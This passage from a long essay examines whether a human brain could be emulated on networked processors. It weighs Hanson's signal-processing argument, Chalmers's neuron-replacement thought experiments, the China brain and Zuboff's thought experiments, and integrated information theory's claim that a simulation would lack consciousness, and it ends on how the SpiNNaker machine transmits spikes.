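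Hanson's best-known evidence is the cochlear implant, an artificial ear that about 200,000 people had when he wrote. An implant doesn't model the ear's tissue in detail. Hanson expects that someone with one real ear and one artificial ear could tell them apart, but the artificial one serves most of the same practical purposes. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had used similar evidence in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), citing an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead's group at Caltech built on chips, with circuits based on the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea. The chips responded in real time with output much like that of the organs, and they used no neurochemicals.

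Hanson also argues that a brain can tolerate a lot of disturbance. People keep functioning after a blow to the side of the head. On moderate doses of drugs, they can still do most of what most jobs require, even when the drugs interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

The drugs are an odd choice of evidence for decoupling, because neurotransmitters are clearly signal variables and the drugs disturb them directly. They better support the claim that a brain can do useful work with somewhat inaccurate signals. Robustness to changes in a variable also doesn't make that variable irrelevant. A car runs as well on half a tank as on a full one, but a model of the car that left out fuel would be wrong about any long drive.

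Hanson mainly claims that emulations could replace people in most of the world's work. That wouldn't take perfect copies, and he writes that the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be plenty. His evidence gives much weaker support to the idea of copying a particular person, and it has no bearing on whether a copy would have experiences.

The implant also fits Lee's complaint that nobody can find the key signals without first understanding the brain. Engineers could build it because they already knew that an ear turns sound into nerve signals, and they could ask patients what they heard. Nobody can describe what a patch of frontal cortex does that precisely. Hanson replied that modellers need only a decent model of how each type of cell processes signals, not an understanding of the brain, and that they already have good models for some types. This is a much smaller task, but it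 will be enough only if a scan also captures whatever makes cells of the same type respond differently.

Stephen Diamond, a reader, challenged Hanson's premise about evolution. He thought evolution was unlikely to produce signal processing that could run on any material, because it moves in small steps from what already exists. Adrian Thompson's evolved chips support his objection, since their operation depended on temperature and position.

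But Thompson's chips also show why this kind of reliance is a disadvantage. A circuit that needs a particular room temperature fails in a warmer room, and animals with brains like that would have left few descendants. Selection should therefore shield signals from anything that varies unpredictably, but it wouldn't shield them from conditions that hardly vary, or that change in step with the signals, as a cell's energy supply does. If Hanson's argument fails, it will probably fail for conditions like these.

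### Whether "signal processor" means anything

The economist Bryan Caplan first accused Hanson of treating a metaphor, the mind as a computer, as literally true. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he did mean it literally, because the standard theory is that the function of minds is to process signals and that brains are the devices that do this. Caplan then argued on Econlib (2012) that Hanson defines "signal processor" so broadly that the term includes rocks, since a rock "processes" signals about the mass and distance of other objects by moving or staying put. If everything is a signal processor, calling the brain one doesn't help us determine whether anyone can copy it.

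Caplan's readers disagreed about this. Lawrence D'Anna replied that rocks don't have high input impedance and low output impedance. An electronic component with both can read a signal without draining it and pass on a result without the next component disturbing it, so influence runs almost entirely from input to output. Urstoff sided with Caplan, writing that dishwashers consist of smaller causal systems, but that doesn't make every causal system a dishwasher.

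Caplan is right about the broad definition, but the decoupling argument uses a narrower one, which covers only devices that an engineer or natural selection shaped to maintain a relation between inputs and outputs. This excludes a rock, because nothing shaped it to signal the mass of its neighbours. Hanson's claim could be false on the narrower definition, so researchers have to check, for each cell type, whether neurons keep their signals separate from everything else.

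Searle makes a related complaint about computation. He says some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him matches the structure of WordStar, an old word processor, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar. He thinks a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the program's states to cause one another. His deeper objection is that physical states count as symbols only when somebody interprets them that way. This objection is weaker against Hanson's argument, which requires the parts of a brain to affect one another in regular ways but doesn't require any of their states to be symbols.

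### Scale separation and the levels of emulation

If Hanson is right, brains should have scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report lists among the assumptions behind whole brain emulation. Scale separation means that, on at least one level between single atoms and the whole brain, a model can reproduce what matters without tracking anything finer.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels:

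| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level mental functions, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in cell membranes |
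| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteins | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9. Layout | Where the complexes sit inside each cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

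In a poll, most participants at the workshop behind the report guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two thought that a copy might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

The physicist Richard Jones argues, in passages quoted in Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that the basic unit of the brain's information processing is the molecule. He says that engineers gave chips a clean layer of digital abstraction, whereas in a brain the information continually remodels the physical connections. Hanson replies that other organs also consist of molecules, and that people have built working replacements for several of them without modelling those molecules. As for remodelling, some programmable chips already rewire themselves as they run.

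Hanson successfully rebuts the general argument that anything made of molecules needs a molecular model. His reply is weaker on remodelling, because a programmable chip rewires itself only in ways its designers specified, and nobody has a specification for the brain. But Jones's evidence doesn't show that level 10 is needed either. Molecules could matter only through their concentrations, as at levels 6 and 7, and Hanson notes that most people who expect emulations to work already expect the scans to need a lot of chemical detail.

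If a brain had to be simulated molecule by molecule, scanning one and running the scan would be hopeless in practice. Rosa Cao makes this point in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022). Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computation. She writes that although a computer can in theory compute anything computable, a simulation can be too inefficient to run in the time and space available. Engineers could still build machines with human-level ability without copying anyone's brain.

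### Replacing neurons one at a time

Hanson's argument is about what a copy would do, while Chalmers argues that it would also have experiences. His principle of organisational invariance holds that if a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience. He intends this as a claim about the laws of nature in our world, and he accepts that a functional duplicate with no experience is logically possible.

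He argues for it by supposing the opposite and looking for trouble:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon duplicate of you, matches your functional organisation but experiences nothing.
2. Then a series of small steps leads from you to Robot. At each step, a chip with the same inputs and outputs replaces one more neuron, so your organisation and behaviour never change.
3. Somewhere along the series your experience either vanishes all at once or fades gradually.
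4. If it vanished all at once, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and the laws of nature would contain a sudden jump unlike any that we know of.
5. If it faded, there would be someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with only faint experiences. At a basketball game Joe would praise the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing tepid pink and murky brown. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
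6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

An appeal to chaos doesn't save the fourth step because, as Chalmers points out, the effect varies continuously with the cause even in a chaotic system. There would therefore be intermediate cases, in which conscious experience would be fading.

The "dancing qualia" argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) is meant to show that a duplicate would also have the same kinds of experience as you. Suppose that silicon gave you a blue experience where neurons give you a red one. Surgeons could fit a silicon backup to part of your brain, with a switch between the two circuits. Each flip of the switch would change the colour you saw. But both circuits would send identical signals to the rest of your brain, so you would never notice the change, even while watching for it. Chalmers finds this harder to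 accept than fading qualia.

Schwitzgebel doesn't find it absurd that Joe could be badly wrong about his own experience. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010), he argues that introspection might well miss a real difference if the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way. This is a good objection, because the experiment is designed so that Joe would describe bright reds whatever he experienced, which means his description isn't evidence for either side. Chalmers relies on a general assumption that sane, attentive people aren't massively wrong about their own experience. This holds in every case we know of, but none of those cases involves a brain that is half silicon.

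Chalmers offers a plausibility argument, which makes it harder to deny that a functional duplicate would have experiences but doesn't rule out the denial. His conclusion is also conditional. If a functional duplicate of you existed, it would probably have your experiences, but the argument doesn't show that anyone can make one.

The series also ends with one chip for each neuron, connected as the neurons were, rather than with a cluster, in which one processor computes the states of thousands of neurons in turn and stores them in memory. Scott Scheule, commenting on Caplan's post, assumed that equally tiny steps could lead to any platform. Perhaps they could, if engineers kept merging neighbouring chips. But the result would have the same organisation only if locations in memory count as components, and integrated information theory, for one, denies that experience would survive the change.

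### When chemistry is part of the function

In Chalmers's thought experiment, each chip has tiny transducers that take in electrical signals and ions. The chip computes a response, and the transducers convert it back into electrical and chemical signals. Cao questions how much such a chip would have to do.

A neuron's output includes everything it does to other cells. Cao also counts the changes a neuron makes to itself, since they alter how it will respond later. Timing matters too, because thought and action have to keep pace with the world. Some substances have two roles, such as ATP, which supplies cells with energy and carries signals between them. Astrocytes, which surround and support neurons, also help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours, including the startle response.

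Cao argues that because of how brains evolved, their metabolism and information processing are inextricably linked, which tightly limits what can perform those functions. She gives the example of a green brain. Although a brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function, there is plausibly no set of green materials that could do everything a brain's actual materials do. Likewise, a chip with all of a neuron's effects would have to take in and release the right molecules in the right places, keep the right time and remodel its own connections, and a chip that did all this might be very nearly a neuron.

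Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain can have a brain's organisation. This is compatible with organisational invariance, Chalmers's claim that anything with that organisation would have the same experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia (astrocytes and similar cells) and the like to realise the organisation that consciousness needs. The principle would then give no reason to think that a mind could run on a cluster. Chalmers's argument for the principle would also be weaker, since it relies on the half-silicon brains in the middle of the series. If no chip can stand in for a neuron among living cells, Joe could not exist, and the argument could not rely on the implausibility of his case.

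Chalmers's paper already contains part of the functionalist reply. If glia matter, he writes, they are components too, and they "will be replaced also". The chips also get simpler as more of the brain is replaced. A chip surrounded by living cells has to exchange molecules with them, but neighbouring chips can use an ordinary digital link instead of transducers. In the finished system, only the parts that connect to the body need to exchange molecules.

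A complete simulation also contains no living neighbours, so a burst of ATP can be a number that one part of the program passes to another. Cao's argument is therefore strongest against a half-replaced brain. It is weaker against a complete copy, where it mostly adds to what the program must compute. That could still be too much. The computation needed to simulate proteins is a serious problem if the copy has to track each one, but a much smaller problem if tracking concentrations is enough.

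The Churchlands also argue that an artificial mind needs only some of a brain's causal powers. Brains can harbour slow viruses and smell bad when they rot, and nobody expects an artificial mind to do either. Demanding all of a brain's powers, they write, would be like demanding that a flying machine lay eggs. Experiments are needed to find out which powers matter for thought.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, suggests that the patterns that matter may appear at some middle level, because living things keep their functions steady while their parts constantly change, much as a tornado keeps its shape while air moves through it. Cao admires the point but doubts that such patterns could exist in very different materials.

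Cao also limits her doubts to the whole collection of states that make up ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about modelling very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and she mentions striking successes in doing so. Her objection is therefore most serious for copying a particular person and least serious for building machines that do particular jobs.

### Brains made of people

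If organisation is all that matters, the components could be people. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, first imagines a humanlike body with a team of little men in its hollow head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the inputs. Each man knows a single rule, like one row of the turnstile's table. For example, when the card reads G and light I17 comes on, one man presses button O191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out a table that describes you. Block then replaces the men with a billion people in China, who communicate by two-way radio and read the current state from satellites. For an hour, they control an artificial body as your brain would.

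Block's readers are supposed to doubt that this system feels anything. If it doesn't, then having the right functional organisation isn't enough for experience. (Later retellings usually make each person a neuron, but in Block's version each person holds one row of the table.)

The difference affects how many people it takes. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, the Churchlands replied that an adequate table would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. A figure that size isn't hard to reach, because a table needs a row for every combination of states. Just 100 million parts that can each be on or off give

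$$2^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{30{,}000{,}000}$$

combinations. A network needs far fewer people, since one for each neuron would take only 86 billion.

The size of the crowd makes our intuitions about it less trustworthy, but it doesn't answer Block's objection. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* calls the story unrealistic but intelligible, so it is fair to ask whether such a system would have a mind. Block also dismisses the complaint that the nation would think too slowly, because we might one day meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films, and we wouldn't deny them minds for that.

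Chalmers answers that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons seems an equally unlikely source of experience, yet we know that it is one. Block anticipated this reply and argues that we have overwhelming reason to ignore the oddness of brains, because we know from our own case that they have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the system winces because somebody designed it to imitate our winces, so its wincing isn't evidence of pain.

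Block is right that the two cases differ, but a lack of evidence that the nation feels anything doesn't show that it feels nothing. His point about imitation also depends on how the designers worked. Imitation explains the wince completely if they wrote a table to match your outward behaviour. But if they copied your brain part by part, the wince would come from the same internal organisation that produces yours and would be harder to dismiss.

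In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Critics objected that brains are parallel networks, unlike one man with a book. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) therefore imagined a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of the nodes and synapses in a network. Together the men produce correct answers, but none of them understands Chinese, and Searle says the whole system has no way to learn what the words mean.

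The Churchlands respond that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also calculate that with one person for each neuron and each connection, a full simulation in the gym would need about 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They don't claim to know that such a system would think, but they believe that should be the default assumption if somebody built it and faithfully modelled all of its pathways on a human brain.

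The intuition that a crowd can't understand what none of its members understands fails, because it would also rule out understanding in brains. Searle allows that a big enough gym full of people might have mental features that the people lack, but he says this would have nothing to do with computation. He argues that one man can do, step by step, any calculation that a parallel network can do, so if the man doesn't understand Chinese just by calculating, neither does the gym. His argument is that symbols have no meaning of their own. This applies equally to one computer or a million, so it gives no special reason to doubt a mind whose parts are spread out.

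### A brain in separate baths

In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, published in an anthology in 1981, scientists keep a dying man's brain in a nutrient bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The scientists plan to connect the halves with wires. When a colleague called Cassander worries that the halves might need to be close together, they ask how the halves could detect that they were apart.

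The scientists abandon the wires for a different reason. Signals would take slightly longer than usual to cross between the halves, while those within each half kept their normal speed, and the mismatch would garble the pattern. Radio would cause the same problem. So they attach a device to each half that plays the impulses it would have received from the other, using a program prepared in advance. The halves no longer exchange signals, and the scientists soon stop bothering to run them at the same time.

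Ten centuries later, each neuron sits in its own bath with an attendant who fires it on schedule. An attendant called Spoilar argues that if distance, causal connection and the order of firings don't matter, one neuron of each type firing once would produce every possible experience. Neurons already fire in every head, so the project would be pointless. People also could no longer trust the experiences that had persuaded them to believe in brains.

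Zuboff's scientists defend every stage by asking how a neuron could know the difference. The question sounds equally convincing each time, but the stages differ causally. When a wire or a radio joins the halves, a change in one half still changes the other, so the organisation survives. When each half plays from a program, it would go on playing the same impulses even if the other half changed or stopped. The firings match, but the halves no longer depend on each other, and functional equivalence consists of that dependence. A functionalist can therefore say that Cassander was right that causal connection matters, though wrong that distance does. The absurd ending refutes the view that the pattern of firing is all that matters, but Chalmers doesn't hold that view. The same answer applies to ThoughtExperiment's desktop computers running on recordings.

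The scientists also gave up on wires and radio too soon. The Churchlands estimate that signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. A 100-kilometre link could therefore replace a ten-centimetre fibre without adding any travel time, as long as the equipment at each end was fast enough. A simulated brain also needn't run in real time. If its links are slow, the program can slow every neuron by the same amount, so that no signal arrives late relative to the others. The brain would then be out of step with a real body, but it could interact with a simulated world slowed to match. Only living neurons would have been stuck with the delay, because nobody can slow them down on demand.

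## The view that a copy would work but not be conscious

A functionalist who thinks Zuboff's recordings would end a mind accepts that experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, applies the same idea strictly to physical parts. If IIT is right, a cluster could run a flawless copy of someone's brain that would experience almost nothing.

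On integrated information theory (IIT), a copy's wiring matters in itself, not only for carrying signals, but its material doesn't matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes IIT as tying consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological, which separates it from functionalism and Seth's biological naturalism. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely matched a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

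### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi and Christof Koch, another neuroscientist, explain the theory in *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015). They begin with five features that they think every experience has, and from each they derive a requirement for any physical system that has experiences:

| Feature of experience | Requirement on the system |
|---|---|
| It exists for the one who has it | The parts must affect one another, not just the outside world |
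| It is this experience and no other | The present state must point to particular past and future states |
| It is a single whole | The system must lose something if it is divided |
| It has definite limits | One definite set of parts must be responsible, at one scale |
| It has structure | Groups of parts must have causes and effects of their own |

Their example of the third feature is the word HONEYMOON. Someone who reads it doesn't have one experience of HONEY and a separate one of MOON, so the system behind the experience can't consist of two independent halves.

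"Affect" has a practical meaning here: an experimenter sets some parts to a chosen state, watches what the others do next, and repeats this for every possible state. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) defines physical existence in these terms and doesn't treat space as basic. A brain scattered among separate baths could therefore still have a single experience, as long as its parts kept affecting one another.

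The derivation is open to question. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved that these features lead to these requirements and no others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that he couldn't see how the requirements produce IIT's particular formula. He asked why, if they did, the formula had changed from one version to the next.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, objects to the second feature. Tononi had compared a light sensor with a person, both facing a dark room. The sensor rules out only that the room is light, while the person rules out everything else they could see. Tononi concluded that ruling out more alternatives means more consciousness. Cerullo agrees that each experience is specific, but he doesn't share the intuition that an experience gets its character from everything it excludes, and he finds no argument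 for that intuition.

### Comparing a system with its parts

IIT measures integration by comparing an intact system with the same system after a cut. A cut divides the parts into two groups and replaces one group's influence on the other with random noise. It works in one direction only, because IIT requires every part both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. The cut that does the least damage determines the result. A simplified version, which looks only at effects and ignores causes, is

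$$\varphi = \min_{\text{cuts}} \; \log_2 \frac{P(\text{next state} \mid \text{intact})}{P(\text{next state} \mid \text{cut})}$$

In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each on or off, and at every step each unit takes on the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, the next state will certainly be A off and B on. If a random input replaces A's signal to B, B comes on only half of the time, so the probability of that next state drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. Replacing B's signal to A in the same way causes the same loss.

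Without feedback, the result changes. Suppose that B still copies A, but A takes its state from something outside the pair. Cutting A's influence on B costs 1 bit as before. Cutting B's influence on A costs nothing, because B never had any. The weakest cut is therefore free, and the pair has no integrated information, however faithfully B follows A. The same calculation works for three units:

| System | Cost of cutting A's influence on the rest | Cost of cutting the rest's influence on A | Integration |
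|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Ring: B copies A, C copies B, A copies C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chain: B copies A, C copies B | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

A ring of a thousand units would also score 1 bit by this measure, because some cut severs just one link. Extra connections raise the score only if they increase the information lost at the weakest cut, so dense wiring alone doesn't guarantee a higher score under IIT.

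Tononi and Koch use this to explain a puzzle about the cerebellum. It has most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose part or nearly all of it don't complain that their consciousness has faded, though they walk unsteadily and slur their speech. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting the connections between them changes little.

Many overlapping groups of units in a brain will score above zero. Under IIT, only the group with the highest score, called a complex, counts as conscious, and any other group that overlaps with it is excluded. In recent versions, the loss at the weakest cut, written φₛ, determines which units form a complex. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness the complex has by adding up all the causes and effects that groups of units specify inside it, together with the relations between them.

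About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict, as a consequence of the rule about overlaps, that if these fibres were gradually weakened, a minimal further change would at some point split one experience abruptly into two. This sensitivity to wiring is more extreme than any in the argument from strokes, but it concerns how many minds there are, not whether a copy could behave correctly.

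### Simulated links and physical links

When one neuron in a brain makes another fire, one physical thing changes another. In a cluster, both neurons may be numbers in memory with only a logical connection between them. That connection is enough to reproduce what the neurons do. But an analysis using integrated information theory (IIT) is based on how the machine's physical components affect one another, not on the program's description.

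Those components are gates, registers and clocks, and their layout stays the same whichever brain the program describes. Tononi and Koch conclude that even an accurate simulation of a human brain would be a mere aggregate of much simpler systems, such as transistors, each with a minimal Φ. Chandaria and colleagues make the same point about feedback, which IIT requires for consciousness. A program on a serial computer can simulate a loop between two neurons, but this doesn't give the hardware the cause-effect power of a real loop.

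Someone who thinks the copy would be conscious could reply that transistors are the wrong units, just as single molecules are the wrong units in a brain. They could instead group the machine's components into larger units that correspond to neurons. IIT permits such grouping, and Tononi and Koch expect the relevant units in a brain to be neurons or small groups of them. But Marshall and colleagues require each larger unit to be an integrated whole too. This requirement is hard for a simulated neuron to meet, because the circuits that update it also update all the others.

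### A four-unit system and its simulator

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through a case small enough to calculate. They designed a basic stored-program computer to simulate a system of four on-off units. The computer is also made of simple on-off units. One set of registers holds the simulated state of the four units, and another holds the rules for changing it. A selector circuit combines the two to find the next state, and a buffer holds that state until the clock triggers the update.

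| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | Yes, with a high Φ for its size | No, φₛ = 0 |
| Smaller complexes | None | 24, each with a Φ of 6 or less |

The target system and the computer simulating it go through the same sequence of states indefinitely, so they are functionally equivalent. But the target is one integrated system, while the computer as a whole has no integration. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's units into larger ones didn't recover the target's structure. They also reprogrammed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system. The new target had a very different causal structure from the first, but the computer's fragments stayed simple and much alike.

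Marshall and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to bottlenecks, central components through which many of the machine's interactions must pass. They argue that a larger computer of the same design could simulate any system but would still break into fragments. A cluster would probably fragment too, because the shared network joining its machines adds more bottlenecks. Confirming that would take a separate analysis, since a modern data centre is very different from the 117-unit textbook design they analysed.

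The result is calculated within IIT, so it is not evidence that IIT is true. It does show, at least for a small case, that the theory implies what Tononi and Koch said it does.

Even systems with the same internal states can differ in this way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes three networks of three on-off units that all work as counters. Each moves through the same eight overall states in the same order when its input is on and stays put when its input is off. But their units connect and interact differently, and their causal structures in IIT differ. Each network is an emulation of the others by Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, which compares overall states regardless of which unit caused which change.

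Chalmers's definition is finer-grained because it lists components and how each depends on the others, so it would distinguish the three counters. Whether it distinguishes the four-unit target from its simulator depends on whether locations in memory count as components. A functionalist who wants to run a mind on a cluster has to accept that they do, while a defender of IIT denies it. Further measurement of the machine would not settle the disagreement, since both sides can agree on every fact about how it works.

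Cerullo turns Chalmers's replacement argument against IIT by having a conventional computer do the artificial neurons' calculations and send them the results by radio. According to IIT, the person's experience must then fade or suddenly stop. A defender of IIT can accept a sudden stop fairly easily, since the theory already predicts a sudden change when the link between the hemispheres weakens. Fading is harder to accept because nothing the half-replaced person did would ever reveal the loss, whereas experimenters can detect a split brain through clever tests of behaviour.

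### Removing feedback without changing behaviour

Critics raise this difficulty in the "unfolding argument". Any network with feedback that runs for a limited number of steps has a twin without feedback. The twin contains a separate copy of the network's units for every step, and each copy influences only the next one. It produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but no unit affects anything earlier in the series. As in the chain of three units, cutting the connections in one direction changes nothing, so the twin has no integrated information.

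Tononi and Koch accept that such twins are possible but say the twins wouldn't be conscious. Critics object that researchers find out whether people are conscious from what they say and do, and the twin says and does the same things. They argue that if the twin's reports count as evidence, they contradict IIT, and if they don't, it is unclear why a person's reports should count as evidence for the theory.

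Part of the answer comes from evolution. Unfolding is extravagant: one day of a human brain's activity, at a step per millisecond, would need

$$(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{7}) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{18}$$

neurons. Tononi and Koch argue that a brain with limited parts and connections can fit in more functions per part if it is integrated. They cite simulations of simple creatures that had to get through mazes and whose brains evolved over 60,000 generations. The better adapted a creature was, the higher its integrated information. If animal brains evolved under similar limits, skilful behaviour is good evidence of integration in an animal, but an engineer with parts to spare can produce the behaviour without it.

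Marshall and colleagues add that IIT should be tested in healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody doubts, and that confidence about machines should depend on how well the theory does there. Other defenders of IIT deny that behaviour settles whether something is conscious. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) cites a reply by Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, who call in their title for a move "beyond functionalism/behaviorism".

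These replies explain how someone could have evidence for IIT, but they don't provide a way to check whether the theory is right about a copied brain. Functionalists have the same problem, because the copy would say it was conscious whichever theory was true.

### Conscious grids

Aaronson attacked from the other side, by looking for systems that have a huge Φ and plainly aren't conscious. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, describes a system that holds a list of n numbers and, at each step, multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights. He uses an older definition of Φ, which adds the influence in the two directions:

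$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A)$$

EI(A→B) is the uncertainty in B's next state when A's inputs are random and B's are fixed. With suitable weights, every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, so no cut is cheap. If each number can take p values, he finds

$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2} \log_2 p$$

which is half of all the information that the system holds. With around 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet all the system does is evaluate a polynomial, an operation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors.

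Adding the two directions would give even the one-way pair of units a score above zero, whereas the newer definition gives it zero. The newer definition doesn't help IIT with Aaronson's system, because influence there is equally strong in both directions. He also considered the objection that a real logic gate connects to only a few others. Some error-correcting codes mix information just as thoroughly, although each output depends on only a few inputs. Sparse links therefore don't guarantee a low Φ, so a conventional computer's low score must come from how its links are arranged.

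Tononi replied in a 2014 essay that accepted the result and argued that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid of a trillion gates would have a Φ of about a million. Gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ no matter how many there were.

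Aaronson appealed to common sense, and Tononi answered that people once thought it was common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. Tononi said a theory should instead fit the facts, such as the cerebellum's irrelevance to consciousness. Aaronson replied that clear cases give a word its meaning. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would conclude that the thermometer was broken. He also asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum doesn't have a separate consciousness, whose loss the person would never notice.

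Aaronson is right about the double standard. Patients' reports show that the cerebellum contributes little to the experience of the person reporting, but they don't rule out that it has experiences of its own. Anyone who takes the idea of conscious grids seriously can't dismiss that possibility as absurd.

Tononi also argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, full of places near, far from, above or below one another, and that a grid has the physical relations needed to create such a space from within. Aaronson pointed out that a rope also looks richly ordered, with points to the left and right of one another, yet IIT denies experience to gates arranged along a rope. This is a fair objection to using a thing's appearance as evidence, but it doesn't affect the calculation.

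The grids also show that IIT doesn't rule out machine consciousness in general. Tononi's 2004 paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, says it should be possible to build conscious artefacts by giving them a high Φ. *AI and Consciousness* says the theory could be even more permissive about machines than its best-known rivals, since under it engineers could straightforwardly design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Adding a large grid to a cluster wouldn't help a copied person, however, because any experience the grid had would be unrelated to the memories and conversation that the rest of the machine was producing.

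### Tests on people

The best-known evidence for IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it stays local or spreads uniformly. Researchers quantify the difference with the perturbational complexity index, which measures how far they can compress the recording. Tononi and Koch report that the index was high in every conscious person tested and dropped distinctly whenever people lost consciousness.

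IIT inspired the index, but it isn't Φ. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Cerullo considers such research consistent with IIT but not specific support for it.

Cerullo invented a rival theory to show how little some of the other evidence for IIT proves. In this theory, called Circular Coordinated Message Theory, consciousness is the amount of information travelling in loops. Its measure, Omicron, compares the whole with its parts much as Φ does. The theory also implies that the cerebellum isn't conscious and that cutting the fibres between the hemispheres produces two minds. Although Cerullo meant it to be trivial, it explains these cases as well as IIT does.

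His parody shows that the cerebellum and split brains support the general idea that feedback between regions matters, but not Φ in particular. A better test would use a prediction that the rival theory doesn't share. According to IIT, a neuron that is silent but able to fire still contributes to experience, because its silence makes some past and future states less likely. If a drug prevented it from firing, it would contribute nothing, even though its activity looked the same. A theory about travelling messages would presumably predict no difference between the two cases.

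Rival groups have also designed experiments together, agreeing in advance on predictions that could count against one side's theory. Marshall and colleagues cite two of these adversarial collaborations. Cogitate, which published in *Nature* in 2025, tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, on which consciousness depends on broadcasting information widely through the brain. INTREPID compares IIT with predictive processing. Such tests can provide evidence about which brain regions matter, since IIT predicts that experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex and not on frontal areas. But even if IIT is right about brain regions, it could be wrong about computers, because its claim about copies also assumes that Φ measures consciousness in any physical system, which experiments on brains alone can't test.

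### What a copy could still do

None of this limits what a cluster could do. Findlay and colleagues accept that a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly by simulating the brain's neurons. Their 117-unit computer simulated its target without error. On their view, a copy could show brain-like activity, do a person's job and answer questions as that person would, with the same memories and temperament. IIT therefore counts against reproducing a mind on networked processors only if the copy must also have the experience.

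Even that conclusion applies only to conventional designs. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether hardware with a more brain-like layout would do better, and they propose calculating the answer. While this remains unknown, the uncertainty matters to anyone who hopes to go on living as the copy, though an employer who wants the copy's work can ignore it.

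## Whether a cluster can carry the brain's traffic

An employer who only wants a copy's work still needs a machine that can run the copy. Networked processors have few links between them, so many signals must share each link. But an electronic link is so much faster than an axon that sharing it may slow the copy very little. The slowdown depends on how many spikes a brain sends, how far they travel and how soon they have to arrive.

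### One wire for many neurons

Engineers who build brain models send information about each electrical pulse, or spike, rather than the pulse itself. *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, by Furber, Lester and colleagues, describes a machine with about a million small processor cores, designed to run up to a billion model neurons at the speed of real ones. Furber and colleagues point out that spikes all have much the same size and shape, so the only information in a spike is which neuron fired and when. SpiNNaker therefore sends a short message containing the neuron's number, and the time it sends the message represents the time the neuron fired. Engineers call this method address-event representation.

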